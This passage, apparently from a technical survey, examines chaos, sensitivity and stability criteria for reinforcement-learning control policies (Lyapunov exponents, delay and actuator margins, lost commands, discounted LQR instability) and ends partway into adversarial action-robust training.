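| Cartpole Balance | 978.6 | 970.5 | 0.0249 | 0.0231 | 370 | 399 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 781.4 | 866.4 | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | 618 | 392 |
| Walker Stand | 973.0 | 961.6 | 0.1688 | 0.0654 | 55 | 141 |
| Walker Walk | 948.6 | 950.7 | 0.1614 | 0.1405 | 57 | 66 |
| Walker Run | 646.3 | 698.4 | 0.1345 | 0.1106 | 68 | 83 |
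| Cheetah Run | 737.7 | 675.2 | 0.0337 | 0.0283 | 273 | 325 |

The exponent fell on six tasks, but only Pointmass became stable. On Cartpole Swingup the exponent rose by more than half. On Walker Walk, an error of 0.0001 now takes only nine more steps to reach size 1. Each value is an average over three training runs, so a change as small as the one on Cartpole Balance could be due to chance.

Young and Pugeault then added random noise to every observation on the six tasks other than Pointmass. The regularised policies earned clearly higher returns than standard Dreamer V3 on four of them and similar returns on Walker Stand and Cheetah Run. The gains did not match the changes in the exponents. Walker Stand had the largest fall in its exponent but no clear gain in return, while Cartpole Swingup gained although its exponent had risen. The regulariser may therefore improve returns partly by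 some means other than lowering the exponent. On Walker Stand, it did keep the robot's movements closer together under noise, without clearly raising the return.

None of these tests included a failed action. If a single lost command leaves a small error in the state, the exponent of the healthy closed loop still describes how that error grows or shrinks. A weakened rotor changes the closed loop, so testers would have to re-estimate the exponents with the fault active.

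Young's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement learning at the edge of chaos*, describes the regulariser as a tunable trade-off between performance and predictability. It also proposes fine-tuning existing policies with a reward for stability. *GIFT* (2026) uses this kind of fine-tuning and drops the task reward entirely in the final stage. The return of a SAC policy on Walker Walk fell only slightly, from 975.7 to 974.4. With PPO, another widely used algorithm, return fell further, from 960.5 to 903.8 on the same task and from 83.5 to 13.3 on Humanoid Stand, which PPO had barely learned before fine-tuning.

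### Fractal returns

Diverging states can also make the return extremely sensitive to the starting state. Wang and colleagues show that this depends on a race between the growth of the error and the discount factor. At step $t$, an initial error $\delta$ has grown to about $\delta e^{\lambda t}$, and discounting multiplies its effect on the reward by $\gamma^t$. The contribution to the return is therefore at most proportional to

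$$\delta\, e^{(\lambda + \ln\gamma)\,t}.$$

If $\lambda < -\ln\gamma$, these contributions shrink over time and add up to a fixed multiple of $\delta$, so a small error has a small effect. If $\lambda > -\ln\gamma$, they grow until the two runs are as far apart as the task allows, at about step $\ln(1/\delta)/\lambda$. The discount at that step limits the effect on the return to the order of

$$\delta^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{-\ln\gamma}{\lambda} < 1.$$

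Mathematicians call $\alpha$ a Hölder exponent. When it is below 1, the return may have no well-defined slope, and its graph can be fractal, meaning it stays jagged at every scale.

Wang and colleagues give an example in which the state is a number between −1 and 1 and the penalty at each step is its absolute value. Suppose the policy multiplies the state by 1.5 at every step until it reaches −1 or 1, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. If the state starts at exactly 0, the total penalty is 0. If it starts at 0.0001, it reaches 1 after 23 steps, and the total discounted penalty is about 81 out of a possible 100. Making the starting error ten thousand times smaller, 0.00000001, reduces the total by only a fifth, to about 65.

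For $\gamma = 0.99$, the threshold is $-\ln(0.99) \approx 0.01$. All seven of Dreamer V3's exponents were above it, and six remained above it after regularisation. For the standard Walker Walk policy, $\alpha$ is about 0.062, so in the worst case, halving the effect on the return requires making the initial error about 68,000 times smaller. For the regularised policy, the factor is about 16,000.

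Exceeding the threshold allows a fractal return but does not guarantee one. For example, if every state gives the same reward, the return is smooth even when the motion is chaotic. Wang and colleagues also note that the return over a finite run is smooth whenever the dynamics are differentiable. It can still be very steep. Rudd-Jones and colleagues derive an upper bound on its slope, which grows exponentially with the length of the run in chaotic systems.

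The theorem also holds for small changes to the policy's weights. Wang and colleagues tested this version by adding random noise of different sizes to the weights and measuring the variance of the return. On a log-log plot of variance against the standard deviation of the noise, a smooth return gives a slope of about 2. The slope was 1.98 for an inverted pendulum. For the acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, the estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.43 at $\gamma = 0.9$. The return of a hopping robot changed almost linearly at $\gamma = 0.8$ but had no usable slope at 0.99. The weights in these experiments were random, so the results concern the landscape that training searches more than the policies it produces.

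Young and Pugeault tested a trained policy by perturbing the walker once at the start of each run, always in the same direction, and varying the size of the perturbation. Small changes in size caused large changes in total reward, and some runs did badly even though the policy performed well on average.

### Divergence without failure

Two robots can both walk safely while out of step, so a large gap between their states is not in itself a failure. A constant lag between two regular gaits gives an exponent of zero. A positive exponent means that the difference between the runs keeps changing unpredictably, but both robots may still stay upright.

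Young and Pugeault found this kind of harmless chaos on the three simple tasks. They treated the sequence of rewards as a trajectory and estimated its Lyapunov exponent. The reward exponent was negative for all three algorithms on these tasks, including Dreamer V3, whose states diverged. It was positive for all three algorithms on the walker and cheetah tasks.

Agents can even be trained to seek out sensitive states. *Bellman Meets Lyapunov* (2026) first trains agents to seek unstable configurations without any task reward, then adapts some of them to locomotion. Two of the simulated bodies needed added joint friction because the agents otherwise spun their free joints faster and faster.

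Chaos prevents long-range prediction of a particular run. Suppose a walker's sensors measure its state to within 0.0001. With a Lyapunov exponent of 0.1614, a simulation started from that measurement is useful for a few dozen steps at most. A safety monitor that simulates further ahead cannot reliably predict a fall. Investigators who replay an accident from rounded log data may not reproduce it, and a successful test from one starting state is weak evidence about a neighbouring one.

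Statistical predictions can survive. Rudd-Jones and colleagues illustrate this with the logistic map, a simple formula that turns each number into the next:

$$s_{t+1} = m\,s_t(1-s_t)$$

When $m = 3.8$, for example, two runs that start close together soon become unrelated, but in the long run both spend about the same share of their steps in each part of the range. Similarly, testers may be able to estimate how often a walker falls even if they cannot predict its next fall.

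Rudd-Jones and colleagues prove that the distribution of returns changes only gradually with the starting state if nearby states lead to similar distributions of next states and $\gamma$ is small enough. Noise in the environment or the sensors can provide this similarity even when individual runs diverge. A fully observed, deterministic system has no such noise, so the theorem offers no improvement over following single runs. Young and Pugeault measured their exponents in deterministic simulators, where the theorem therefore does not guarantee that a small change in the starting state has only a small effect on the return. Testers can still estimate a failure rate from many randomly drawn starting states.

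The chaos sometimes comes from the environment rather than the policy. Rudd-Jones and colleagues also trained agents to steer a swimmer through chaotic flows that it was too weak to overcome, much as a light drone might have to fly through turbulence. On the logistic map, however, the agents learned to suppress the chaos by holding the system near a point it would otherwise leave.

### Sensitivity to the policy's weights

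The exponents so far describe a disturbance to the state under a fixed policy. Developers introduce a different disturbance when they retrain or update the policy, because this changes its weights and can alter the action it chooses at every step.

In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) studied how a single training update changes the return. They took 600 policies from training runs of TD3, SAC and PPO and applied 1,000 different updates to each, always starting from the original policy. They then ran each updated policy for 1,000 steps. The policy and environment were deterministic, so differences in return came from the updates.

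Policies with similar average returns after an update differed widely in how much those returns varied. Rahn and colleagues measured very low returns by counting how often the return fell below half of its most common value. This happened after some updates for many policies, and after roughly one in ten updates in the worst cases. Two policies for a hopping robot had similar returns but moved differently. One had a curved gait that was sometimes faster but more likely to fail after an update, while the other hopped upright and was very stable.

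The failing policies earned rewards at almost the same rate as the successful ones until a sudden misstep. The walker then fell and the run ended, while the cheetah got stuck in a position that earned little reward and only sometimes recovered.

Rahn and colleagues used this to make existing policies less fragile. Before accepting a training update, their procedure samples the returns that further updates would produce and computes the CVaR, the average of the worst returns. It rejects the update if the CVaR falls too far. Forty training steps with this check reduced the frequency of bad returns more than forty ordinary steps did, but each update requires many extra runs.

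In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) look for a method that needs less computation. In standard PPO, a second network, the critic, predicts the average return. They replace it with a critic that predicts the whole distribution of returns, and they penalise either the distribution's skewness (asymmetry) or its kurtosis (the weight of its tails). The table shows the standard deviation of the return after an update, averaged over ten training runs and rounded to whole numbers.

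| Method | Walker2D | Hopper | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 799 | 234 | 106 | 265 |
| PPO with rejected updates | 643 | 207 | 89 | 370 |
| Distributional PPO | 1,246 | 234 | 94 | 313 |
| With kurtosis penalty | 196 | 58 | 77 | 413 |
| With skewness penalty | 227 | 142 | 98 | 288 |

The kurtosis penalty cut the spread by about 75 per cent on Hopper and Walker2D, with similar returns. On HalfCheetah, ordinary PPO was best and the kurtosis penalty was worst. Jabs and colleagues suggest that the penalties help where the critic's predictions correlate poorly with the actual returns, and HalfCheetah had the strongest correlation, at 0.74. But this explanation is incomplete, because Ant and Hopper had almost the same correlation (0.49 and 0.50), yet the penalty reduced the spread by 27 per cent on Ant and 75 per cent on Hopper. Oddly, the skewness penalty, as written, penalises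 a long tail of good outcomes and favours a long tail of bad ones.

The training algorithm matters too. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) perturbs the weights of successful policies by increasing amounts until half of the altered copies can no longer do the task. Policies trained with evolution strategies tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO policies did, depending on how large a loss of return counted as failure and how many copies had to fail.

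## Which stability criteria matter for deployment

Lyapunov exponents describe errors too small to do harm by themselves. Before deploying a policy, an operator also needs to know how hard a push it can absorb, how late its commands can arrive, how much strength its actuators can lose and how often an action can go missing. Control engineers have a separate criterion for each of these, and a policy can do well on one and badly on another. A very small system is enough to show this:

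$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t + w_t$$

The state $x_t$ is a single number with a target of 0, $u_t$ is the executed action and $w_t$ is a disturbance. Very roughly, $x$ could be the tilt of a pole balanced on a cart, which grows by 20 per cent per step if nothing corrects it. The policy pushes back in proportion to the state, $u_t = -k x_t$, so the closed loop is

$$x_{t+1} = (1.2 - k)\,x_t + w_t.$$

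The policy's gain is $k$. With $k = 1.2$ the policy removes any error in one step, and with $k = 0.7$ it halves the error each step. If every action arrives on time and at full strength, 1.2 looks like the better choice.

### Lyapunov and asymptotic stability

An equilibrium is a state that the undisturbed closed loop never leaves, which here is $x = 0$. Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, call it stable if for every distance $\epsilon > 0$ there is a distance $\delta > 0$ such that

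$$|x_0| < \delta \;\Rightarrow\; |x_t| < \epsilon \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0.$$

An equilibrium is stable if, for any chosen distance, the state stays within that distance of the equilibrium whenever it starts close enough. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if, in addition, every run that starts close enough converges to it.

Without disturbances, $x_t = (1.2-k)^t x_0$, so the example is asymptotically stable when $0.2 < k < 2.2$. At $k = 0.2$ it is stable but not asymptotically stable, because an error of 0.1 stays at 0.1 forever. At $k = 0.1$ the error grows by 10 per cent per step.

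A Lyapunov function can establish stability without a formula for every future state. It is a continuous function $V$ that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and that never increases from one step to the next. If $V$ strictly decreases everywhere except at the equilibrium, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. For $k = 0.7$, the function $V(x) = x^2$ meets this stricter condition because each step reduces it by 75 per cent.

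In a linear system with several state components, a matrix replaces the multiplier $1.2 - k$. The system is asymptotically stable if every eigenvalue of the matrix has magnitude below 1. Engineers can apply the same test to a nonlinear system by approximating it with a linear one at the equilibrium. Passing the test then guarantees recovery only from sufficiently small errors, and the test does not determine how small they must be.

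### Region of attraction

The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the closed loop returns to the equilibrium. In the example it contains every state, but only because the policy's actions are unbounded. If the actuator can deliver at most 1 unit in either direction, the strongest possible push at $x = 5$ only just cancels the growth, since $1.2 \times 5 - 1 = 5$. Beyond that point the state grows without bound, so the region of attraction is $|x| < 5$ for both gains. No other policy could enlarge it without a stronger actuator.

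Faults can shrink this region. At half strength the actuator delivers at most 0.5, and the region becomes $|x| < 2.5$. The system then cannot recover from a push to $x = 3$, although it would have recovered without the fault.

The region also determines how many actions in a row the system can miss and still recover. Starting from $x = 1$, eight missing actions take the state to 4.3, and the policy can still bring it back. A ninth takes it to 5.16, and the policy no longer can. Starting from $x = 3$, the system can miss only two. These counts assume no disturbance arrives in the meantime.

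### Invariant safe sets

A safe set contains the states that the operator accepts, such as those in which a robot is upright and clear of obstacles. A system that is in the safe set now may not stay there. Suppose the example counts as crashed when $|x|$ exceeds 6. At $x = 5.5$ it has not yet crashed, but even at full push it moves to 5.6, 5.72, 5.86 and then 6.04.

A set is positively invariant if a run that starts in it never leaves. An invariant safe set is a positively invariant set that contains only acceptable states. With the actuator limit of 1, the set $|x| \le 3$ is invariant for both gains as long as disturbances stay within 0.4, because the worst next state is $1.2 \times 3 - 1 + 0.4 = 3$. If the actuator has only half its strength, the set is not invariant even without disturbances, because $1.2 \times 3 - 0.5 = 3.1$.

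Invariance does not require the state to settle or the agent to achieve anything. Dong, Zhao and Huang give the example of a vehicle that keeps driving in circles, which is safe but unacceptable (*Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*).

### Bounded disturbances

A drone in a steady wind never settles exactly on its target. Input-to-state stability requires its deviation to stay in proportion to the wind, loosely speaking. Culbertson, Cosner and colleagues (2023), in *Input-to-State Stability in Probability*, give the definition for systems that move in steps:

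$$|x_t| \le \beta(|x_0|, t) + \rho\Big(\sup_i |w_i|\Big)$$

The term $\beta$ is the remaining effect of the starting error, which fades to zero over time. The term $\rho$ grows with the largest disturbance and is zero if there is no disturbance.

Without the actuator limit, and with disturbances no larger than $W$, the policy with $k = 0.7$ satisfies

$$|x_t| \le 0.5^t\,|x_0| + 2W.$$

With $k = 1.2$ the deviation is at most $W$ after one step. A constant actuator bias has the same effect as a constant disturbance, so a bias of 0.1 leaves the state at 0.1 with $k = 1.2$ and at 0.2 with $k = 0.7$.

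*Differentially Private Average Consensus* (2015) restates the standard result that every asymptotically stable linear system is input-to-state stable. Once a linear system is known to be asymptotically stable, the useful addition is therefore the size of the bound on how far disturbances can push its state, which operators can compare with the distance to the nearest obstacle. An asymptotically stable nonlinear system may not be input-to-state stable. In the example, where the actuator limit is 1, a constant disturbance of 1.1 drives the state away from 0 whatever the policy does.

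Many execution failures are not bounded disturbances. A dropped action has the same effect as a disturbance of $kx$, which is large when the state is large. To bound that disturbance, we must first show that the state stays bounded, which is what the criterion was supposed to establish.

Gaussian noise causes a different difficulty because it has no largest value. Culbertson and colleagues show that a system with such noise eventually leaves every bounded set. With $k = 1.2$, the state after each step is the latest disturbance. The chance that the state is more than four standard deviations from 0 is about 1 in 16,000 at any one step. The chance that this happens at least once is 47 per cent in 10,000 steps and 99.8 per cent in 100,000.

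Culbertson and colleagues therefore propose a weaker property, in which the bound holds with probability $1 - \epsilon$ over a finite number of steps. They applied it to a simulated two-legged robot walking over steps of random height. The weaker property gave useful guarantees for a wider range of terrain than the worst-case bound, although the estimated failure probabilities were still pessimistic.

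### Delay margin

With a delay of one step, the executed action is $-k x_{t-1}$, and the undisturbed closed loop becomes

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t - k\,x_{t-1}.$$

Solutions of this equation are combinations of powers $z^t$, where $z$ satisfies $z^2 - 1.2z + k = 0$. The loop is asymptotically stable if both values of $z$ have magnitude below 1, which requires $0.2 < k < 1$.

The policy with $k = 1.2$ therefore fails. Its full-sized correction arrives after the state has changed and pushes the state past the target. The resulting swings grow by a factor of $\sqrt{1.2} \approx 1.095$ per step. With $k = 0.7$ the factor is $\sqrt{0.7} \approx 0.837$, so the swings die out.

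The delay margin is the longest delay at which the closed loop is still stable. It is zero steps for $k = 1.2$ and one step for $k = 0.7$. With a delay of two steps, the loop is stable only if $0.2 < k < 0.566$, and with a delay of five steps, no value of $k$ stabilizes it.

These limits apply to policies that react only to the delayed state. A policy that accounts for its queued commands can safely apply a gain of 1.2 to the state it predicts, if its model of the system is accurate.

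Testers can measure the delay margin of a neural-network policy without a model of the system. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) describes an experiment that resets the system near its equilibrium, gives the policy observations that are $d$ steps old and checks whether the run is stable. Repeating this with different values of $d$ brackets the margin. The result is local, so a policy that tolerates a delay near the equilibrium may not tolerate it after a hard push.

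### Actuator-strength margin

If an actuator delivers a fraction $e$ of each command, the closed loop is $x_{t+1} = (1.2 - ek)\,x_t$. It is asymptotically stable when $0.2 < ek < 2.2$. The policy with $k = 1.2$ is therefore stable only when $e$ is above $1/6$, or about 17 per cent, while the policy with $k = 0.7$ is stable only when $e$ is above $2/7$, or about 29 per cent.

Too much strength is also a problem, for example after a technician fits a more powerful motor. The upper limit is 1.83 times the intended strength for $k = 1.2$ and 3.14 times for $k = 0.7$. Engineers call the range of tolerated strengths the gain margin.

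A system can lose much of its performance before it reaches the edge of this range. At half strength both policies are still stable, but disturbances of size $W$ can now push the state as far as $2.5W$ with $k = 1.2$ and $6.7W$ with $k = 0.7$.

Faults also interact. With one step of delay, stability requires $0.2 < ek < 1$, so the policy with $k = 1.2$ is unstable at full actuator strength but becomes stable if the actuator weakens to 80 per cent. Testing each fault separately would miss this, and could also miss two faults that are harmless alone but cause a failure together.

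Good average performance does not guarantee a usable gain margin. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) revisits John Doyle's classic example of a controller that sees only noisy measurements and has the lowest possible expected cost. The controller is stable only if the actuator delivers between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times the commanded input, so an actuator that is 2 per cent too weak or 0.1 per cent too strong makes it unstable. Optimal controllers for the corresponding problem with a fully visible state have provably good margins, so this controller is fragile because its information is incomplete.

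### Mean-square stability under lost commands

Suppose each command gets lost with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the actuator then does nothing. The state multiplies by 1.2 after a loss and by $1.2 - k$ after a delivery. A long enough series of losses can make any particular run go badly, so the criterion uses an average. Schenato (2009), in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?*, calls the closed loop mean-square stable if the average of $x_t^2$ over all runs tends to zero. In the example,

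$$\mathbb{E}[x_{t+1}^2] = \big[1.44\,p + (1-p)(1.2-k)^2\big]\,\mathbb{E}[x_t^2],$$

and stability requires the factor in square brackets to be below 1. For $k = 1.2$ this means $p < 1/1.44 \approx 0.694$. For $k = 0.7$ it means $p < 0.75/1.19 \approx 0.630$. If there are also independent random disturbances with zero mean and a fixed variance, the average settles at a finite level under the same conditions.

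Schenato gives a critical loss probability above which no linear policy can stabilise an unstable system. For a system with one state component, this probability is 1 divided by the square of the growth factor, which is again $1/1.44$. The policy with $k = 1.2$ therefore tolerates as high a loss probability as any linear policy could.

This ranking depends on what the actuator does when a command is missing. Many actuators repeat the last command they received. After $k = 1.2$ has brought the state from 1 to 0, repeating the command of $-1.2$ moves the state to $-1.2$, and repeating it again moves the state to $-2.64$. With $k = 0.7$, the state goes from 1 to 0.5, and two repeats move it only to $-0.1$ and then $-0.82$.

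Finding the critical loss rate requires tracking the last command as well as the state. The averages of $x^2$, the squared last command, and the product of the state and the last command are enough. The critical rate is 0.245 for $k = 1.2$ and 0.431 for $k = 0.7$, so the $k = 1.2$ policy, which previously tolerated more losses, now tolerates far fewer than the other. Even smaller gains raise the critical rate further, towards 0.694 as $k$ falls towards 0.2, but recovery becomes extremely slow.

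Schenato compared two responses to a lost command: repeating the last command and doing nothing. The comparison used the total penalty on errors and actions, with the best gain for each response. Neither was always better, even for systems with one state component, because the result depended on the loss probability and on how heavily errors were penalized relative to actions. Repeating the last command makes sense while the system is far from its target, when the right action changes slowly, and doing nothing makes sense near the target, where the right action is close to zero.

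The first of the criterion's two weaknesses is that it assumes losses are independent, whereas real radio links often fail for several steps at a time. Suppose that once an outage starts, it continues at each step with a fixed probability. With $k = 1.2$ and ongoing disturbances, the mean square grows without limit if outages last more than about 3.3 steps on average, however rarely they start. A link that loses only 1 per cent of commands, but in long outages, can therefore be worse than one that loses half of them independently.

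The other weakness is that a few extreme runs can dominate the average. With $k = 0.7$ and a loss rate of 0.7, the mean square grows by 8.3 per cent per step, yet the error in a typical run shrinks by 7.7 per cent per step, so its Lyapunov exponent is negative. Testers who watched a handful of runs would probably conclude that the system was stable. The pessimistic mean-square result is often more useful for a safety case, because crashes happen in the rare runs that diverge.

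### Recovery time

Recovery time is the number of steps between a disturbance and the return to normal operation, so it depends on what counts as normal. Suppose normal means $|x| \le 0.1$ and a push moves the state to 1. Without faults, the policy with $k = 1.2$ recovers in 1 step and the policy with $k = 0.7$ in 4.

With one step of delay, $k = 0.7$ produces this sequence after the push:

$$1,\; 1.2,\; 0.74,\; 0.05,\; -0.46,\; -0.59,\; -0.38,\; -0.05,\; 0.21,\; \dots$$

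The state first enters the normal range at step 3 but leaves again, and it enters for good at step 14. Defining recovery as the first return would give a recovery time less than a quarter as long as requiring the state to stay in the range.

Dong and colleagues sort a wheeled robot's situations into risk levels by its distance from the nearest obstacle, and estimate from recorded runs how often it moves between levels. They measure recovery as the number of steps the robot takes to first return from the most serious level short of a crash to the level with negligible risk. They did not verify this property in their experiments because the available software could not compute it.

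Recovery time matters most when disturbances come often. A system that needs 14 steps to recover but is pushed every 10 steps never fully recovers, and its errors can add up. When recovery time is averaged only over the runs that recovered, testers should also report how many runs failed.

### Why the margins conflict

The table collects the results for the two policies. None of them includes the actuator limit, and each fault acts alone.

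| Property | $k = 1.2$ | $k = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to recover from 1 to within 0.1 | 1 | 4 |
| Largest lasting deviation, disturbances up to $W$ | $W$ | $2W$ |
| Delay margin | 0 steps | 1 step |
| Tolerated actuator strength | 0.17 to 1.83 | 0.29 to 3.14 |
| Critical loss rate, actuator does nothing | 0.694 | 0.630 |
| Critical loss rate, actuator repeats | 0.245 | 0.431 |

A strong correction helps when actions arrive weakened or not at all, because the actions that do arrive must make up for what was lost, but it hurts when actions arrive late or more than once, because they correct an error that no longer exists. Making the policy stronger or gentler therefore improves some margins and worsens others, and engineers cannot choose well without a fault model.

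Learned policies are far more complicated than a single gain, so their margins need not conflict in the same way, but there is some evidence of similar conflicts. Dong and colleagues found that their robot's safety, robustness, resilience and other properties could conflict with each other, and that standard training did not improve them. An overall robustness score would hide such conflicts, so a safety case should state each margin separately.

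### An optimal policy can be unstable

The gains of 1.2 and 0.7 were chosen by hand. Training would choose a gain by minimising a cost, or equivalently by maximising a return, and even perfect training can choose an unstable one. Suppose that actions are expensive, the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.6, and the policy should minimise

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 0.6^t\,\big(x_t^2 + 20\,u_t^2\big).$$

This is a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) problem, in which the system is linear and the cost is quadratic. The lowest possible cost from state $x$ has the form $Px^2$, and $P$ solves a Riccati equation, which for this system is

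$$P = 1 + \frac{0.6 \times 1.44 \times 20\,P}{20 + 0.6\,P}.$$

This simplifies to $0.6P^2 + 2.12P - 20 = 0$, so $P \approx 4.27$. The optimal gain is

$$k = \frac{0.6 \times 1.2\,P}{20 + 0.6\,P} \approx 0.136.$$

The multiplier is then $1.2 - 0.136 = 1.064$, so the state grows by about 6 per cent per step. The discounted cost stays finite because, at each step, the squared state is multiplied by about 1.13 and its weight in the sum by 0.6, so each term is about $1.13 \times 0.6 \approx 0.68$ times the previous one. The table shows the discounted cost from a starting state of 1 for several gains.

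| Gain $k$ | Multiplier per step | Discounted cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no action) | 1.2 | 7.35 |
| 0.136 (optimal) | 1.064 | 4.27 |
| 0.21 | 0.99 | 4.57 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 12.71 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 29.80 |

The unstable policy has about a third of the discounted cost of $k = 0.7$ and a seventh of that of $k = 1.2$. A short test would not expose the instability either, since the state is still below 2 after ten steps. After 27 steps the state passes 5, and an actuator with a limit of 1 could not bring it back. A gain of 0.21 would make the system stable and raise the discounted cost by only 7 per cent.

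Without discounting this cannot happen in a standard LQR problem. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, explain that the optimal cost from each state is then itself a Lyapunov function, since every step reduces the remaining cost by the amount just paid. With discounting, the remaining cost $V$ changes by

$$V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t) = -(\text{cost at step } t) + (1-\gamma)\,V(x_{t+1}).$$

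The last term can outweigh the first. In the first step of the optimal policy from $x = 1$, the first term has magnitude 1.37 and the last term is $0.4 \times 4.83 = 1.93$, so $V$ rises from 4.27 to 4.83.

de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, study the same problem in systems with several state components. Their main example has two, and its optimal policy is unstable for discount factors between 0.02 and 0.12. Without any control the system is stable, with eigenvalues of 0.97 and −0.97, so it is the optimal policy that destabilises it. The optimal policy is also stable for discount factors below 0.02, which means that raising the discount factor a little can cause instability as well as cure it.

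Their remedy is to search for a stable policy as close as possible to the optimal one. In the example, its cost was less than 0.1 per cent above the optimum at every discount factor. Another of their methods, which guarantees a limit on the cost, was up to 30 per cent worse. They also show that simple stability tests can be far too strict. One earlier test certifies the example only for discount factors of at least 0.97, while their own simpler test certifies it for those of at least 0.30.

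A discount factor close enough to 1 guarantees stability in problems of this kind. In the scalar example, the threshold is about 0.69, and at 0.99 the optimal gain is 0.43, which is comfortably stable. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for continuous-time systems, where a stable solution exists only if the discounting leaves enough weight on the future.

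Results for nonlinear systems need further assumptions. *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) proves a weaker property for systems with random disturbances, called recurrence, in which the state keeps returning to a bounded set. Designers adjust the discount factor to obtain recurrence. *Stability analysis of optimal control problems with time-dependent costs* (2022) extends earlier results on discounting to deterministic systems whose costs change over time in other ways.

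Reinforcement learning often uses discount factors around 0.99, so the example with 0.6 exaggerates the danger. With a quadratic cost, the discounted total can stay finite if the state grows by a factor of less than $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$ per step. At 0.99 that allows growth of up to 0.5 per cent per step, which would still multiply an error by about 150 over 1,000 steps. Instability is even easier to miss with bounded rewards, because their discounted sum is finite whatever the state does. A good discounted return therefore does not prove stability, and testers should run the policy for much longer than the $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps that dominate its return.

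### Tasks with no resting point

A walking robot never comes to rest, so convergence to an equilibrium is the wrong goal. Vernade and colleagues use the simulated Half-Cheetah as an example. Its reinforcement learning objective is to run as fast as possible, with no prescribed path for its joints, whereas control theory usually starts from a target state or reference movement.

The states of a regular gait form a closed loop called a limit cycle, and stability can refer to the whole cycle. Bof and colleagues define convergence to a set $M$ by the distance from the current state to the nearest point of $M$. A robot that stumbles and then resumes the same gait half a step late has fully recovered by this definition, even though it never rejoins the trajectory it would have followed without the stumble. *Phase Uncertainty to State Stability of Continuous Periodic Orbits* (2017) applies the ideas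 of input-to-state stability to such cycles.

The walkers that Young and Pugeault trained were chaotic and had no regular cycle to return to. For policies like these, the natural requirement is that the robot stays in a safe set of states, such as those with the torso above a certain height. The set must also exclude states in which the robot is still upright but can no longer avoid a fall, like the state 5.5 in the scalar example.

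With unbounded random disturbances, no bounded set is invariant. Culbertson and colleagues describe a suitable replacement, boundedness in probability:

$$\mathbb{P}\Big\{\max_{t \le K} |x_t| \le M\Big\} \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

The claim must include the number of steps, $K$. If a robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling at each step, independently of the others, it falls in 9.5 per cent of runs of 1,000 steps and in 63 per cent of runs of 10,000 steps. A test of 1,000 steps is therefore weak evidence of how the robot will perform over a working day, which involves many more steps.

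Recurrence would be too weak a criterion for deployment. It requires the state to keep returning to a bounded set but allows any number of excursions in between, and one of them could be a fall down a flight of stairs. Staying in a safe set does not ensure progress, so the safety requirement must be paired with a performance measure, such as average speed.

### The criteria side by side

| Criterion | Fault or disturbance covered | Blind spot |
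|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov stability | One small error in the state | The error may never die out |
| Asymptotic stability | One small error in the state | How large an error the system can absorb, and how long recovery takes |
| Region of attraction | One push or a short series of failed actions | Further disturbances during recovery; faults that shrink the region |
| Invariant safe set | Any disturbance within the stated limits | Progress on the task; disturbances beyond the limits |
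| Input-to-state stability | Continuing bounded disturbances and constant bias | Unbounded noise; faults that grow with the state |
| Boundedness in probability | Random disturbances over a stated number of steps | Anything after that number of steps |
| Delay margin | A fixed delay | Varying delays; large errors; other faults at the same time |
| Actuator-strength margin | A constant loss or excess of strength | Poor performance inside the margin; delay |
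| Mean-square stability | Commands lost at random | Long outages, if the analysis assumes independent losses |
| Recovery time | One disturbance of a stated size | Runs that never recover; brief returns that do not last |

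## Training agents to withstand failed actions

Suppose an agent can reach its goal by walking four steps along the edge of a cliff or by taking a longer detour inland. The cliff path is worth 6 if nothing goes wrong, the detour is worth 2, and a run that ends in a fall is worth −100. Standard training assumes that every step goes where the agent chose, so it produces an agent that walks along the cliff. Now suppose that each step on the edge fails with probability $\alpha$, and that a failed step goes over the edge. The agent survives all four steps with probability $(1-\alpha)^4$, so the expected value of the cliff path is

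$$6(1-\alpha)^4 - 100\left[1-(1-\alpha)^4\right] = 106(1-\alpha)^4 - 100.$$

| Failure probability per step | Chance of a fall | Value of cliff path | Value of detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.5 per cent | 2.0 per cent | 3.90 | 2 |
| 1 per cent | 3.9 per cent | 1.82 | 2 |
| 2 per cent | 7.8 per cent | −2.23 | 2 |
| 10 per cent | 34.4 per cent | −30.45 | 2 |

The detour is better once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.96 per cent. An agent can learn this only if its training takes failed actions into account.

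### Training against an adversary

In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) model failed actions as the work of an adversary, a second policy $\bar\pi$ that interferes with the agent's actions to minimize the return. They propose two versions, which differ in how the executed action $\tilde a_t$ is determined.

In the probabilistic version (PR-MDP), the adversary sometimes takes over completely:

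$$\tilde a_t = \begin{cases} \pi(s_t) & \text{with probability } 1-\alpha \\ \bar\pi(s_t) & \text{with probability } \alpha \end{cases}$$

In the noisy version (NR-MDP), it interferes a little at every step:

$$\tilde a_t = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(s_t) + \alpha\,\bar\pi(s_t).$$

The objective is the same in both:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\bar\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,\tilde a_t)\right].$$

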